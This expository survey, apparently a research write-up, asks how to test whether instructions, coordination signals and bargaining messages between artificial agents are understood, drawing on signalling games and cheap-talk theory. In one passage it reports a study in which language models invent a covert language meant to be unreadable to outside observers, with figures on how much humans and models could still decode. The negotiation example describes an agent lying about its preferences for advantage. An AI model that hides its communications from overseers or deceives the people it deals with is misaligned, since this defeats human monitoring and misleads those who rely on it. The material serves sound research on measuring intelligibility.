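# Measuring whether instructions, coordination signals and bargaining messages between artificial agents are understood

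## Messages, games and the usual tests of understanding

Artificial agents are programs that observe a situation and choose actions, and many can send each other messages. In the field of emergent communication, agents start with symbols that have no meaning. They develop a protocol, the rule by which they choose messages and respond to them, as training rewards them for succeeding at a task. Newer work starts with language models, which can already use English but may shorten it and make it less familiar. In both cases, researchers have to test whether the receiver, the agent that must act on the sender's message, can use it, and whether outsiders can understand it. Intelligibility is how well an outsider, human or machine, can say what a message conveys and use it correctly.

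Researchers built most of the standard tests for one kind of game, in which the sender describes an object and the receiver picks it out. Many messages are instead meant to instruct the receiver, settle a joint plan, or win a better deal from an agent with different interests. Whether the standard tests still measure understanding for these messages depends on why they worked in the original game.

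### The signalling game and the referential game

The philosopher David Lewis described the underlying game in 1969. The world is in one of several states, and only the sender knows which. The sender picks a signal from a fixed set, and the receiver sees the signal and picks an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players want the receiver to choose it.

Suppose a red cup and a blue cup stand on a table and a coin toss decides which is the target. The sender sees the result and sends A or B. The receiver then picks a cup, and each player earns a point if it is the target. If the sender uses A for red and B for blue, and the receiver reads the letters that way, they score every time. They also score every time if both use the reverse code. Lewis called such arrangements signalling systems, and nothing about the letters makes one better than the other.

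Both are Nash equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is also a Nash equilibrium for the sender always to send A and the receiver always to take the red cup, which is right half the time. The sender gains nothing by starting to use B, because the receiver ignores the letters, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to the letters, because they carry no information. Game theorists call this babbling, and players can get stuck in it even when they want exactly the same thing. With three or more states, there are also partly informative equilibria, where one signal covers two states and another picks out the third.

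A referential game is a signalling game in which the states are objects. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes one round. The sender observes an object and sends a message. The receiver gets the message and a handful of candidate objects, and tries to pick the right one from among "distractors", which are like the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. Both agents then receive a reward that depends on the choice, and the training procedure uses it to adjust their neural networks. Over many rounds, the agents develop a use for the symbols. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an early version with realistic pictures, in which the sender saw two photographs drawn from about 500 categories and could send only one symbol to identify the target.

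### How much a message carries, and what it costs to lie

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For states s and messages m it is the sum, over all pairs, of

p(s,m) × log₂ [ p(s,m) / (p(s) × p(m)) ].

With a perfect code for the two cups, only two pairs occur (red with A, blue with B), each half the time, whereas chance alone would produce each a quarter of the time. Each term is therefore ½ × log₂ 2, and the sum is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The sender who always sends A gets 0 bits. A careless sender who picks the right letter three times in four produces each matching pair with probability 3/8 and each mismatched pair with probability 1/8. The matching pairs contribute about 0.44 bits and the mismatched pairs −0.25, for a total of about 0.19 bits, perhaps less than one would expect from a sender who is usually right.

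A sender who picks the *wrong* letter three times in four also gets 0.19 bits, because mutual information measures the link between message and state, not whether the message is true or whether anybody acts on it.

The letters in this game are cheap talk, a term from economics. Lazaridou and Baroni list three properties of such messages: sending them does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, they commit the sender to nothing, and they need not be true. The possibility of lying is harmless between the two cup players, since a lie would lose the liar a point. It matters in a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When two parties haggle over a price, for example, both prefer a deal to no deal, but every coin one gains comes from the other. A receiver in such a game has reason to question why the sender chose its message, and how much the sender will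 reveal depends on how far their interests diverge.

### The usual tests

Four measures turn up again and again.

The simplest test of understanding compares the receiver's accuracy, the share of rounds in which it picks the target, with the accuracy it would get by guessing.

Another is to put a person in the receiver's place and see whether that person can guess the object from the message.

Context independence measures whether each word is used for only one feature of the object. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) define the calculation in *Emergent Language*. The tester finds the word that best predicts each feature, multiplies the probability of the word given the feature by the probability of the feature given the word, and averages the products over all features. A score of 1 means a perfect match between words and features.

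Topographic similarity measures whether similar objects get similar messages. The tester calculates the distance between each pair of objects and between their messages, then computes the rank correlation of the two lists of distances.

Two codes for four objects show what these last two measures add.

| Object | Orderly code | Shuffled code |
|---|---|---|
| red cup | KX | KX |
| red ball | KY | LY |
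| blue cup | LX | LX |
| blue ball | LY | KY |

In the orderly code the first letter gives the colour and the second the shape, and both measures equal 1. The shuffled code swaps the two balls' messages. A receiver trained on it can still pick the right object every time, because every object has its own message. But K and L no longer stand for colours. Context independence falls to 0.625 and topographic similarity (computed by counting differing features and differing letters) to −0.5. An outsider would find the shuffled code harder to learn than the orderly one, though the two receivers do equally well.

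Real agents often end up with a code much worse than the shuffled one. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) trained pairs of agents on a referential game with coloured shapes. The receivers reached 97% accuracy on familiar concepts and 98% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. But the adjusted mutual information between messages and concepts such as "red triangle", which corrects for chance and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04. The agents had many different messages for red triangles, apparently tied to peculiarities of the individual pictures. When sender and receiver had to communicate about a whole concept, each seeing different examples of it, accuracy dropped to 88% on familiar concepts and 75% on new ones, while the adjusted mutual information rose to 0.66. Lazaridou and Baroni report that agents trained on photographs succeeded nearly as often when they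 later played the same game with blobs of random noise, so their symbols did not refer to objects such as dogs and cars.

High accuracy shows that a code exists and that this receiver can use it, but it is no evidence that a person would recognise the code.

### How far the field rests on one game

Peters and colleagues reviewed 181 publications up to June 2024. They list 86 papers under referential games, 45 under grid worlds (simple maps on which agents move) and 10 under question-and-answer games, with some papers appearing more than once. Most of the studies were fully cooperative, with agents sharing all their rewards. A few mixed shared and individual rewards, and they found only one in which agents competed with no common goal.

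*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) distinguishes games where communication is itself the goal from games where it helps with something else, such as navigation, negotiation or working out who in a group is lying. The measures above come mostly from the first kind, of which the referential game is the best known.

Researchers still use referential games to study communication between language models, as in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (September 2026). This is reasonable because the game gives an objective score even when nobody can read the messages.

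In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether outsiders can follow a protocol. They used four models from 2024 and 2025 that handle both images and text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A sender described one of ten images, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. In one condition the sender used ordinary language. In a second it was told to invent a concise language, and in a third it was told to invent a language that a partner could follow but an uninformed observer could not. Fifteen people and the four models then tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's descriptions without having seen its invented vocabulary.

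| Sender's language | GPT-4o as observer | Average of the four models | Human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (five words) | 97% | 80% | 85% |
| Concise (one word) | 71% | 47% | 43% |
| Covert (five words) | 53% | 33% | 31% |

People lost most of their ability to follow, but not all of it. At 31% they were still picking the right flag three times as often as chance, so the covert descriptions leaked. The concise language was nearly as opaque to people as the covert one, although nobody had asked for secrecy there. (Its descriptions were also shorter, so the two rows do not isolate the effect of the code.)

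The scores of the intended partners are as informative as those of the outsiders. A GPT-4o receiver that had the sender's covert vocabulary chose correctly 98% of the time. A receiver that had only invented its own vocabulary for the same pictures was correct 71% of the time, and an observer running on the same model, which wasn't told that a special language was in use, was correct 53% of the time. For a receiver running on a different model, Qwen, the corresponding figures were 94%, 43% and 27%. Much of the apparent unreadability came from not knowing the sender's vocabulary. An intelligibility score applies to a particular observer with particular background knowledge, so it is hard to interpret if the report doesn't say what the observer knew.

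### Why one score is enough there, and where it stops being enough

In all these experiments the tester knows what a correct reading would be. In the cup game, the state of the world is that the red cup is the target, the sender wants the receiver to take it, and both players have an interest in that happening. A single count of correct picks covers all three because they involve the same cup. Nobody has to decide whether the signal A is a statement ("it's the red one") or a command ("take the red one"), because no test in this game could distinguish the two and the answer would make no difference. The players also cannot succeed reliably without a code, which is why Lazaridou and Baroni remark that success in a referential game "trivially depends" on establishing one.

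In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models treat a fictional alien. One agent sees the symptoms and can act on the patient, while the other has the table of treatments and sends back instructions. Every character in a message uses up time. The table changes from round to round, so the same instruction may go with different symptoms in different rounds. An outsider who tried to translate an instruction by matching it to an illness would find no stable match, and might conclude that the message is meaningless. The agent treating the alien doesn't need to know the illness, only which face of the alien to treat, how hard and for how long.

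The team's score is also a poor measure of whether messages are understood, because a team can fail for other reasons. In one run, two copies of the model Opus 4.7 wrote a procedure as "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" and succeeded in 80% of rounds. In another run, a pair of the same model wrote the same procedure as "Sustained gentle tone at all 6 faces 12s, start L, let fade." Anyone can follow the second version, but that pair never succeeded because it ran out of time.

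The usual tests fail differently when a message coordinates a joint plan. Suppose two delivery robots earn a point each if they go to the same door, left or right, and one of them sends "left". The message describes no object, and the sender has observed nothing that it could report. The message's mutual information with the state of the world is zero because the game has no state to describe. Context independence and topographic similarity cannot be computed without an object that has features. Yet if both robots go left because of the message, it has worked. They would also meet every time if they were just in the habit of using the left door, even if the channel were full of noise. Peters and colleagues make the general point that agents with few actions to choose from can often coordinate without communicating. To separate the effect of the message from that of habit, a tester has to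 interfere with the message and watch what the receiver does.

Agents' interests also conflict in bargaining. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a negotiation game from 2018 in which two agents divide a set of items, each with private values for them. One agent may value peppers highly and cherries not at all. The agents exchange messages and proposals, and if they don't agree within ten turns, neither gets anything. A sender who quite likes cherries might write: "Cherries are worth nothing to me, so I need all the peppers." The request is clear, but the claim about cherries is a lie meant to win a larger share. The receiver may understand all of this and refuse, or may disbelieve every word and accept because time is running out. Acceptance therefore doesn't prove that the message persuaded the receiver, nor does refusal prove that the receiver misunderstood it. A human judge who reports that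 the sender doesn't care for cherries has understood the sentence but is wrong about the sender's preferences.

There is no longer one object for everything to point to, and the tester has to answer separately questions that the referential game settled all at once:

- What does the message report, if anything, about the world or about the sender's own plans and values?
- What does it ask the receiver to do?
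- What does the sender stand to get from sending it?
- What does the receiver make of it, in what it comes to believe and in what it does?

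## Deciding whether a message reports, instructs or promises

A tester has to decide what counts as understanding a message before testing whether a receiver has understood it, and Lewis's signalling game does not settle this. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, illustrate the problem with the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern in the belfry if British troops are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Revere prepares the defences to match. One lantern could mean "the British are coming by land", "prepare the land defences", or both. Lewis's theory covers only when the sexton hangs the lantern and what Revere does on seeing it, so it gives no basis for choosing between these readings.

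In *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, Franke defines Lewis's two readings. The indicative meaning of a message is the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. For the single lantern, each set has one member, and that state and that act always occur together.

Whether a message is read as an instruction or a report matters when something unexpected happens. Suppose Revere sees one lantern, the signal for an attack by land, and sends his men to the shore. If the lantern was an imperative message, one whose function is to get the receiver to act in a certain way, he either misread it or disobeyed. If it was a report, he may have understood it and also heard from a scout that the troops had gone back to their boats. A tester who compares only his act with the lantern would count a misunderstanding in both cases.

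### Who does the thinking

*Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) develops Lewis's suggestion that reports and instructions differ in which side has to deliberate. A message is a report if the sender passes on what it sees and the receiver has to work out what to do. It is an instruction if the sender works out what should happen and the receiver does it. Lewis called a signal neutral when both descriptions fit. Doctors mostly give instructions because patients usually cannot decide for themselves what is best for their health, whereas people who can make their own decision would rather have the facts.

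Whether a signal reports or instructs can matter to a translator, as the alarm calls of California ground squirrels show. The squirrels usually give one call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the air call for a ground predator that is already close and the ground call for a bird that is still far off. This pattern would fit Huttegger's suggestion that the air call is an instruction to take cover at once, and the ground call a report that leaves listeners time to decide.

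Huttegger's game has two states, each with one correct act. In one state the sender should deliberate and the receiver should act without delay, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both players earn a point if the act and the division of labour are right, and nothing otherwise. In simulations of evolution, where strategies that earn more than average spread, every population ended up using one message as an instruction and the other as a report. In another version, the players earned half a point if the act was right but the wrong player had deliberated. About 80% of populations still reached the full division of labour, and in the rest one player did all the deliberating.

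This shows that such a division of labour can evolve, but the payoffs reward it directly, so the model is weak evidence that deliberation is what makes a message an instruction. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports a further objection from Franke that field linguists don't identify imperatives by checking who deliberated before speaking. Chen replies that Huttegger also had animal signals in mind, and the practice of linguists does not obviously apply to those. The invented symbols of artificial agents are probably closer to animal signals in this respect. But many simple neural networks do the same amount of computation whatever they receive, so a tester can't look for a pause and would have to find where the information needed for the choice comes together, which is harder to observe.

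### What the message carries information about

Kevin Zollman raised a different objection in 2011, that every message in Huttegger's perfect equilibria gives complete information about both the state and the act. Intuitively, a report should specify the state and leave the act open, and an instruction should do the reverse.

Zollman's own game, as Chen describes it, has one sender and two receivers who must do different things. Suppose there is a parcel at one door and a pallet at the other, and the doors are north and south. One robot carries parcels, another carries pallets, and only the dispatcher knows which load is where. The dispatcher can send both robots the same message, N when the parcel is at the north door and S when it is at the south. The parcel robot then goes to the door that matches the letter, and the pallet robot goes to the other door. The dispatcher can instead send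 N to the robot that should go north and S to the one that should go south, and each robot goes to the door that matches its letter.

Both arrangements work every time. With the shared message, someone who knows only that a robot received N can infer where the parcel is, but not which way the robot went. With separate messages, the same person can infer which way the robot went but learns nothing about the loads, because some robot receives N in every round. Zollman counts the shared messages as indicative and the separate ones as imperative.

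The contrast appears only when the tester pools messages across receivers with different jobs and ignores who received each one. If the log shows that N went to the parcel robot, an analyst can work out both the parcel's location and the robot's destination under either arrangement. Most experimenters have that log, and many games have only one receiver.

Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, use a looser criterion that needs only one receiver. They ask whether pleasure and pain describe the world or command us to act. They treat a state as indicative if it is more informative about the world than about behaviour, as imperative if it is more informative about behaviour, and as both if it is equally informative about each. They offer this comparison as defeasible evidence, not as a definition.

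### Three soils and one valve

A sensor in a greenhouse finds the soil dry, salty or healthy, each a third of the time. A second agent controls a water valve but cannot see the soil. Dry soil needs water, and so does salty soil, because water flushes the salt out. Healthy soil needs the valve shut. The sensor sends A for dry or salty soil and B for healthy soil. The second agent opens the valve on A and keeps it shut on B, so the valve is always in the right position.

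Without a message, the uncertainty about the soil is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Message B removes all of it. Message A, which is sent two-thirds of the time, leaves two equally likely soils, or 1 bit, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits. The messages therefore carry 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits, or 58% of the information about the soil.

The right act is less uncertain to begin with, since opening the valve is correct two times in three:

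⅔ × log₂ (3/2) + ⅓ × log₂ 3 = 0.918 bits.

Either message removes all uncertainty about the right act, so the messages carry 100% of the information about the act, compared with 58% of the information about the state. This suggests, but may not establish, that A means "open the valve".

Even the formal criteria disagree on this. By Zollman's standard, A is imperative because it settles the act but not the soil. B settles both, so it is neither imperative nor indicative, although it belongs to the same code and the same receiver obeys it just as reliably. On the criterion of Martínez and Barlassina, a tester who compares percentages gets "imperative", while one who compares bits gets a tie, 0.918 against 0.918. The tie arises partly because a message can't carry more bits about the act than about the state if the state fully determines which message the sender picks. Measured in bits, no message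 from such a sender could be purely imperative.

Another, simpler reason for doubt is that A may be a coarse report meaning "the soil is dry or salty". The sender has two symbols for three soils, so one symbol must cover two of them. If it covers the two soils that need the same treatment, the receiver can still always choose correctly. If it covered dry and healthy soil instead, the receiver could be right only two-thirds of the time. A pair that exchanged nothing but reports would therefore settle on this same code. English has many coarse reports too. "Poisonous" covers mushrooms with quite different toxins, all of which call for the same act, and people still understand the word as a description rather than an instruction.

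*Asymmetric Linguistic Conventions* (Onofri, 2025) discusses a game with the same structure, devised by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that has three equally likely states, two signals and two responses. Onofri argues that the receiver's conventional response in this game does not match the content of the signal. If so, a tester cannot infer the content from the response alone.

The figures would also be the same if the receiver had its own soil sensor and ignored the message. *Signals that make a difference* draws this distinction between signals that carry information about acts and signals that affect them.

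### Giving the receiver something of its own to know

A receiver can combine a report with whatever else it knows when deciding what to do, but it is supposed to follow an instruction regardless. The two can therefore lead to different actions when the receiver knows something relevant that the sender does not.

Suppose it now rains in half the rounds, regardless of the soil's condition, and rain waters the bed well enough that the valve should stay shut. Only the receiver sees the rain gauge, and the sender keeps using A and B as before.

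| | Receiver treats A as a report | Receiver treats A as an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What it does on A | opens the valve only if dry outside | always opens the valve |
| Message's information about the soil | 0.918 bits (58%) | 0.918 bits (58%) |
| Message's information about the receiver's act | 0.252 bits (27%) | 0.918 bits (100%) |
| Rounds with the right act | 100% | 67% |

Two receivers that were indistinguishable in the original game now differ by a third of their score. Changing the receiver's payoff also distinguishes them. If water becomes so expensive that only the healthiest beds are worth saving, a receiver that treats A as a report will stop opening the valve.

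A receiver that has never learned what rain does will ignore the gauge whatever A means, so the tester should first let it practise with the gauge in rounds where it can see the soil for itself. The receiver may also be bad at combining any two sources. As a control, the tester can give it the same fact about the soil in a form it already handles well. If it takes the rain into account there but not after A, the message probably works as an instruction.

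The opposite result is harder to interpret, because a receiver that keeps the valve shut in the rain may have taken A as a report, or as an order that it overruled for a good reason. It helps to test the sender as well, by telling it, but not the receiver, that salty soil should now stay unwatered. If the sender switches to B for salty soil, it is choosing messages for the acts they produce, whereas if it keeps sending A, it is using messages to classify the soil.

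The receiver's private knowledge may also concern the language. In *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009), players are unsure how well their partner commands the shared language. This uncertainty creates a mismatch between the states that a message indicates and the acts that it induces, even when the players' interests coincide. A sender with no symbol for salty soil might send A because it has no better option, and a receiver that suspects this should hesitate before acting on A.

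Chen gives the receiver private information from the start and lets the agents develop a way to mark the difference. The sender sees two facts about the world and sends a two-part message, while the receiver sees a third fact. The sender's first fact determines whether the receiver's observation matters. If it doesn't, the sender's second fact determines the correct act; otherwise, the receiver has to combine that second fact with its own observation.

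In the equilibria Chen focuses on, each part of the message corresponds to one of the sender's facts. One part works as a marker, roughly "just act on this" or "take this into account", and the other gives the content. The same content can appear with either marker, just as "The door is closed" and "Close the door" are about the same state of affairs. Chen criticizes the earlier models for omitting this distinction, not for being wrong. Their messages have no parts, so nothing in them could serve as a marker, and Zollman's equilibria contain either reports or instructions but never both.

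Agents that learned by simple reinforcement sometimes found such codes. The game has 24 stable arrangements in which the pair always acts correctly, but only eight are codes of this kind. About one in three of the runs that ended in perfect play produced one of these eight. A pair can score perfectly without a readable marker. In one of the other arrangements, for example, the content symbol stands for one fact under the first marker and for its opposite under the second.

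A sceptic could read even the tidy code as two reports, one of which is about whether the receiver's observation matters. Chen accepts this reading as legitimate and claims only that the other reading is also plausible. Chen mentions, but does not pursue, an extension in which the receiver first chooses whether to look at its own information. That version seems the most useful for a tester, who could record whether the receiver looks.

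### From grammar to obligations

Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, calls the meanings that evolve in standard signalling games hybrids between assertions and directives. To separate the two, Franke starts from the criteria linguists use to distinguish clause types across languages. One of the paper's two models distinguishes assertions from imperatives by what they denote, and the other by their practical effect. The second model needs more than a signalling game because a directive changes what its recipient is supposed to do, so norms have to evolve along with meanings.

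Grammatical marks help to some extent when agents write ordinary English, but "The tank is nearly empty" has the form of a report and may well be a request. When agents compress their language, the marks can disappear, as they did in the GlossoGen instruction "TONE6lg12 bell-ring". Norms matter even more for messages that no signalling game in this debate covers, such as promises. A message is a promise because the sender now owes something, and in promising the sender is neither describing the world nor trying to make the receiver act.

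A practical way to classify a message is by what would have to happen for it to succeed. Martínez and Barlassina draw the standard contrast between the two basic types, in which a report is true or false and a command is satisfied or not. The same approach extends to proposals, promises and threats.

| Type | Example | It succeeds if | Why it may fail though the receiver understood |
|---|---|---|---|
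| Report | "The soil is dry." | the soil is dry | the sender was mistaken or lied |
| Instruction | "Open the valve." | the receiver complies | the receiver refused or was unable |
| Proposal | "You water, I'll ventilate." | the receiver accepts and both do their part | the receiver wanted a better deal |
| Promise | "I'll refill the tank tonight." | the sender refills it that night | the sender broke its word |
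| Threat | "Open that valve and I'll cut the power." | the sender cuts the power if the receiver opens the valve | the sender was bluffing |

A receiver has understood an instruction if it knows what would count as complying, whether or not it complies. One way to test this is to give it an incentive to comply. If a receiver refuses to follow "open the valve" when water is expensive, but opens the right valve when someone else pays for the water, it understood the instruction.

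Threats are hard to test because the sender has to carry them out only if the receiver defies them. If receivers always give way, the log contains no evidence about which threats were bluffs. The tester has to make a receiver defy some threats and see whether the sender carries them out.

Finer classifications exist; the benchmark M3-Bench, for example, uses 15 labels. One message also often has several functions. "I'll ventilate if you water" is both a proposal and a conditional promise. It can succeed as a proposal but fail as a promise, so it needs a score for each.

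### Private beliefs or public commitments

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they wanted programs from different companies to exchange messages. They designed agent communication languages, the best known being KQML and the standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Every message in these languages carries an explicit label such as "inform" or "request". The rules of these languages set how a message's type is marked, but left open what a program must do to use a label correctly.

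FIPA defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent may "inform" another that the soil is dry only if it believes this, intends the receiver to believe it too, and does not think the receiver already knows whether it is dry. This describes sincere people fairly well, but Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that it makes a poor standard, because outsiders cannot see the beliefs and intentions of a program somebody else wrote, and so cannot tell whether it is following the rules. Singh wanted the meaning of messages to rest on public conventions and on the commitments that agents make to each other. An agent that informs another that the soil is dry is then accountable for that being true. An agent that promises to refill the tank is committed to refilling it, and anyone can check whether it has.

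In *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (2000), Michael Wooldridge defines a language's semantics as verifiable if an independent observer can determine whether an agent conforms to it. When the rules mention beliefs, access to the program's code is not enough, because there is no agreed way to say which beliefs an arbitrary program has. A standard could define belief in terms of the program's internal states, and checking conformance would then be a problem of logic, though possibly a very hard one.

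Singh's view is the better one for scoring the outcomes in the table, because every condition there concerns something a tester can observe, at least in a simulated environment where the tester controls the soil, the tank and the power. The tester can check whether a language model refilled the tank without deciding whether it "really" intended to.

But public commitments alone don't distinguish a sender whose sensor is broken from one that lies about the soil. Both violate the same commitment in the same way, though most people would want to treat them differently. Commitments also leave out what the receiver came to believe, which a translator may try to preserve. And in cheap talk nothing enforces a commitment, so the receiver can rely on a promise only as far as the sender has reasons to keep it. A tester can partly answer questions about what the agents believed or intended by recording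 what each had observed when it sent or received the message. If the sensor showed healthy soil and the sender reported dry soil anyway, a broken sensor can't explain the report.

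## Calculating how much a self-interested sender can be expected to say

If a tester studies messages between two agents and can say only roughly what the sender had seen each time, the tester may have failed to learn the code, or the messages may have been vague. A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's often does better by being vague. Before collecting any messages, the tester can calculate how much information such a sender has reason to give, because the calculation uses only the two sides' payoffs and the odds of each state.

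In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give two simple cases. A company has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give an applicant, Sally, the one that suits her ability. Her ability is equally likely to be high or low, and only she knows which. If she also wants the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and her answer can carry 1 bit. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will say "high" either way. Her answer then carries 0 bits, so a tester who can't predict her ability from it hasn't missed any information.

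Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when, and only when, it is true. "My ability is high" is self-signalling in the first case but not in the second. Many mixed-motive games fall in between, because the sender wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point.

### A sender who always wants a little more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this situation. In the greenhouse example, the sensor now measures the soil's dryness, t, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the second agent chooses an amount of water, a. The second agent loses (a − t)², so it does best when a equals t. The sensor works for someone who sells the tomatoes but doesn't pay for the water, so its loss is (a − t − b)², which is smallest when a equals t + b. The bias, b, is the distance between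 the sender's and the receiver's preferred actions, and both agents know its size.

An exact code cannot last when the sender is biased. With a bias of 0.05 and a receiver that believes every number, a sender that sees 0.40 will report 0.45. If the receiver learns to subtract 0.05, the sender will add 0.10 instead, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this escalation makes talk useless only if messages must be precise. If the receiver recognises only a few messages, the next one up may be a bigger exaggeration than the sender wants.

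Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium has this form. The sender divides the scale into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself was right.)

To find the intervals, call the cut points t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. A receiver that learns only that the state lies between two cut points minimises its average squared loss by choosing the midpoint. Now take a sender whose soil is exactly at the cut point tᵢ. It must be indifferent between the message for the interval below and the message for the interval above. If it preferred the upper one, so would senders slightly below the cut, and the cut would not be where it is. This sender wants tᵢ + b, so that amount has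 to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½ × [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The sender is tempted to exaggerate upwards, so the higher messages have to be vaguer. Vaguer messages overshoot by more, which makes exaggerating less tempting.

If the lowest interval has length L, the N intervals have lengths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the scale:

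N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With a bias of 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the next two have lengths 0.333 and 0.533. The cut points are therefore 0.133 and 0.467, and the receiver gives 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733 units of water in response to the low, middle or top message. A sender that sees 0.40 wants 0.45. The middle message would get it 0.15 too little and the top one 0.28 too much, so the sender truthfully sends the middle one.

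The interval fully determines the message, so the information the messages carry is

0.133 × log₂(1/0.133) + 0.333 × log₂(1/0.333) + 0.533 × log₂(1/0.533) = 1.40 bits.

The same steps give the most informative equilibrium for any other bias.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Cut points | Information | Reduction in receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.023 to 0.737 | 2.55 bits | 96% |
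| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 1.40 bits | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.88 bits | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.47 bits | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0 bits | 0% |

The last column compares the receiver's average loss with its loss if it heard nothing and always gave 0.5. This follows a measure that Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) use in *The Algorithmic Advantage* because a count of bits can include information the receiver can't use. In one of their examples, the sender uses one message for both the lowest and the highest state and another for everything in between. The messages carry information about the state, but the receiver's best response to either is the same middle action, so it gains nothing by listening.

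A tester who knew none of this might ask an observer to name the dryness to the nearest hundredth. With a bias of 0.05, even an observer who understands everything the messages convey can only pick one value from each interval, and will be right 3% of the time, against 1% for blind guessing. The protocol would look almost unreadable. If the tester instead asks which of the three intervals the soil is in, the same observer scores 100%, against 53% for someone who always names the largest interval.

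### Statements about what the sender will do

A sensor's report doesn't change how dry the soil is, but a sender that announces what it is about to do can still do something else. Farrell and Rabin therefore add a second condition, that the message be self-committing. A message is self-committing if the sender has an incentive to do what it said once it thinks the receiver believes the message.

The two delivery robots that earn a point each for going to the same door meet both conditions. A robot that says "left" and expects to be believed does best by going left, and a robot that is going right has no reason to make the other think it is going left. If the sender picks each door half the time, its message can carry 1 bit about where it will go.

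The prisoner's dilemma, which Farrell and Rabin present as a joint project, is at the other extreme. Two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. "I'll work hard" is not self-committing, since slacking pays better whatever the other partner does. It is not self-signalling either, since a slacker also wants a hard-working partner. By this calculation, there is no reason to expect such a message to carry any information.

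The disputed case is a stag hunt that the game theorist Robert Aumann analysed in 1990. Two hunters each choose what to hunt, and catching a stag takes both of them. The first number in each cell is the payoff to Artemis, one of the hunters.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says "I'll hunt stag". The message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by hunting stag too and only 8 by hunting hare. But it isn't self-signalling. If Artemis plans to hunt hare, she still wants Calliope to believe the message, because she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and only 7 if Calliope competes for hares. Artemis has a reason to say "stag" whatever she plans to do, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the message and that talk should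 not change how the game is played.

Farrell and Rabin "see the force" of this argument but suspect that talk will still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. One reason to agree with them is that Artemis gains from the lie, but less than she would from telling the truth. If she is confident that Calliope believes her, she does best by hunting stag. She has a reason to say "stag" and then hunt hare only if she doubts that the message will work.

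If p is the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag, hunting stag is worth 9p on average and hunting hare is worth 8p + 7(1 − p). Stag is better only when p is above 7/8. If a message raised Calliope's confidence from 50% to 80%, she would have learned a lot but would still hunt hare.

Experiments with people partly support both sides. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's conjecture directly. Players coordinated well when the sender chose a signal before choosing an action, and largely failed to coordinate without talk. Behaviour appeared to change when the sender chose the action first, as one would expect if coordination depends on self-commitment, since a message can't commit a player who has already moved. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) also found that talk moved players towards the better outcome, but agreements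 were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice, as in Aumann's game.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open-weight language models play four kinds of game, including a stag hunt, for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. Across the games, the share of rounds in which both models chose the cooperative action was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, and payoffs were higher too.

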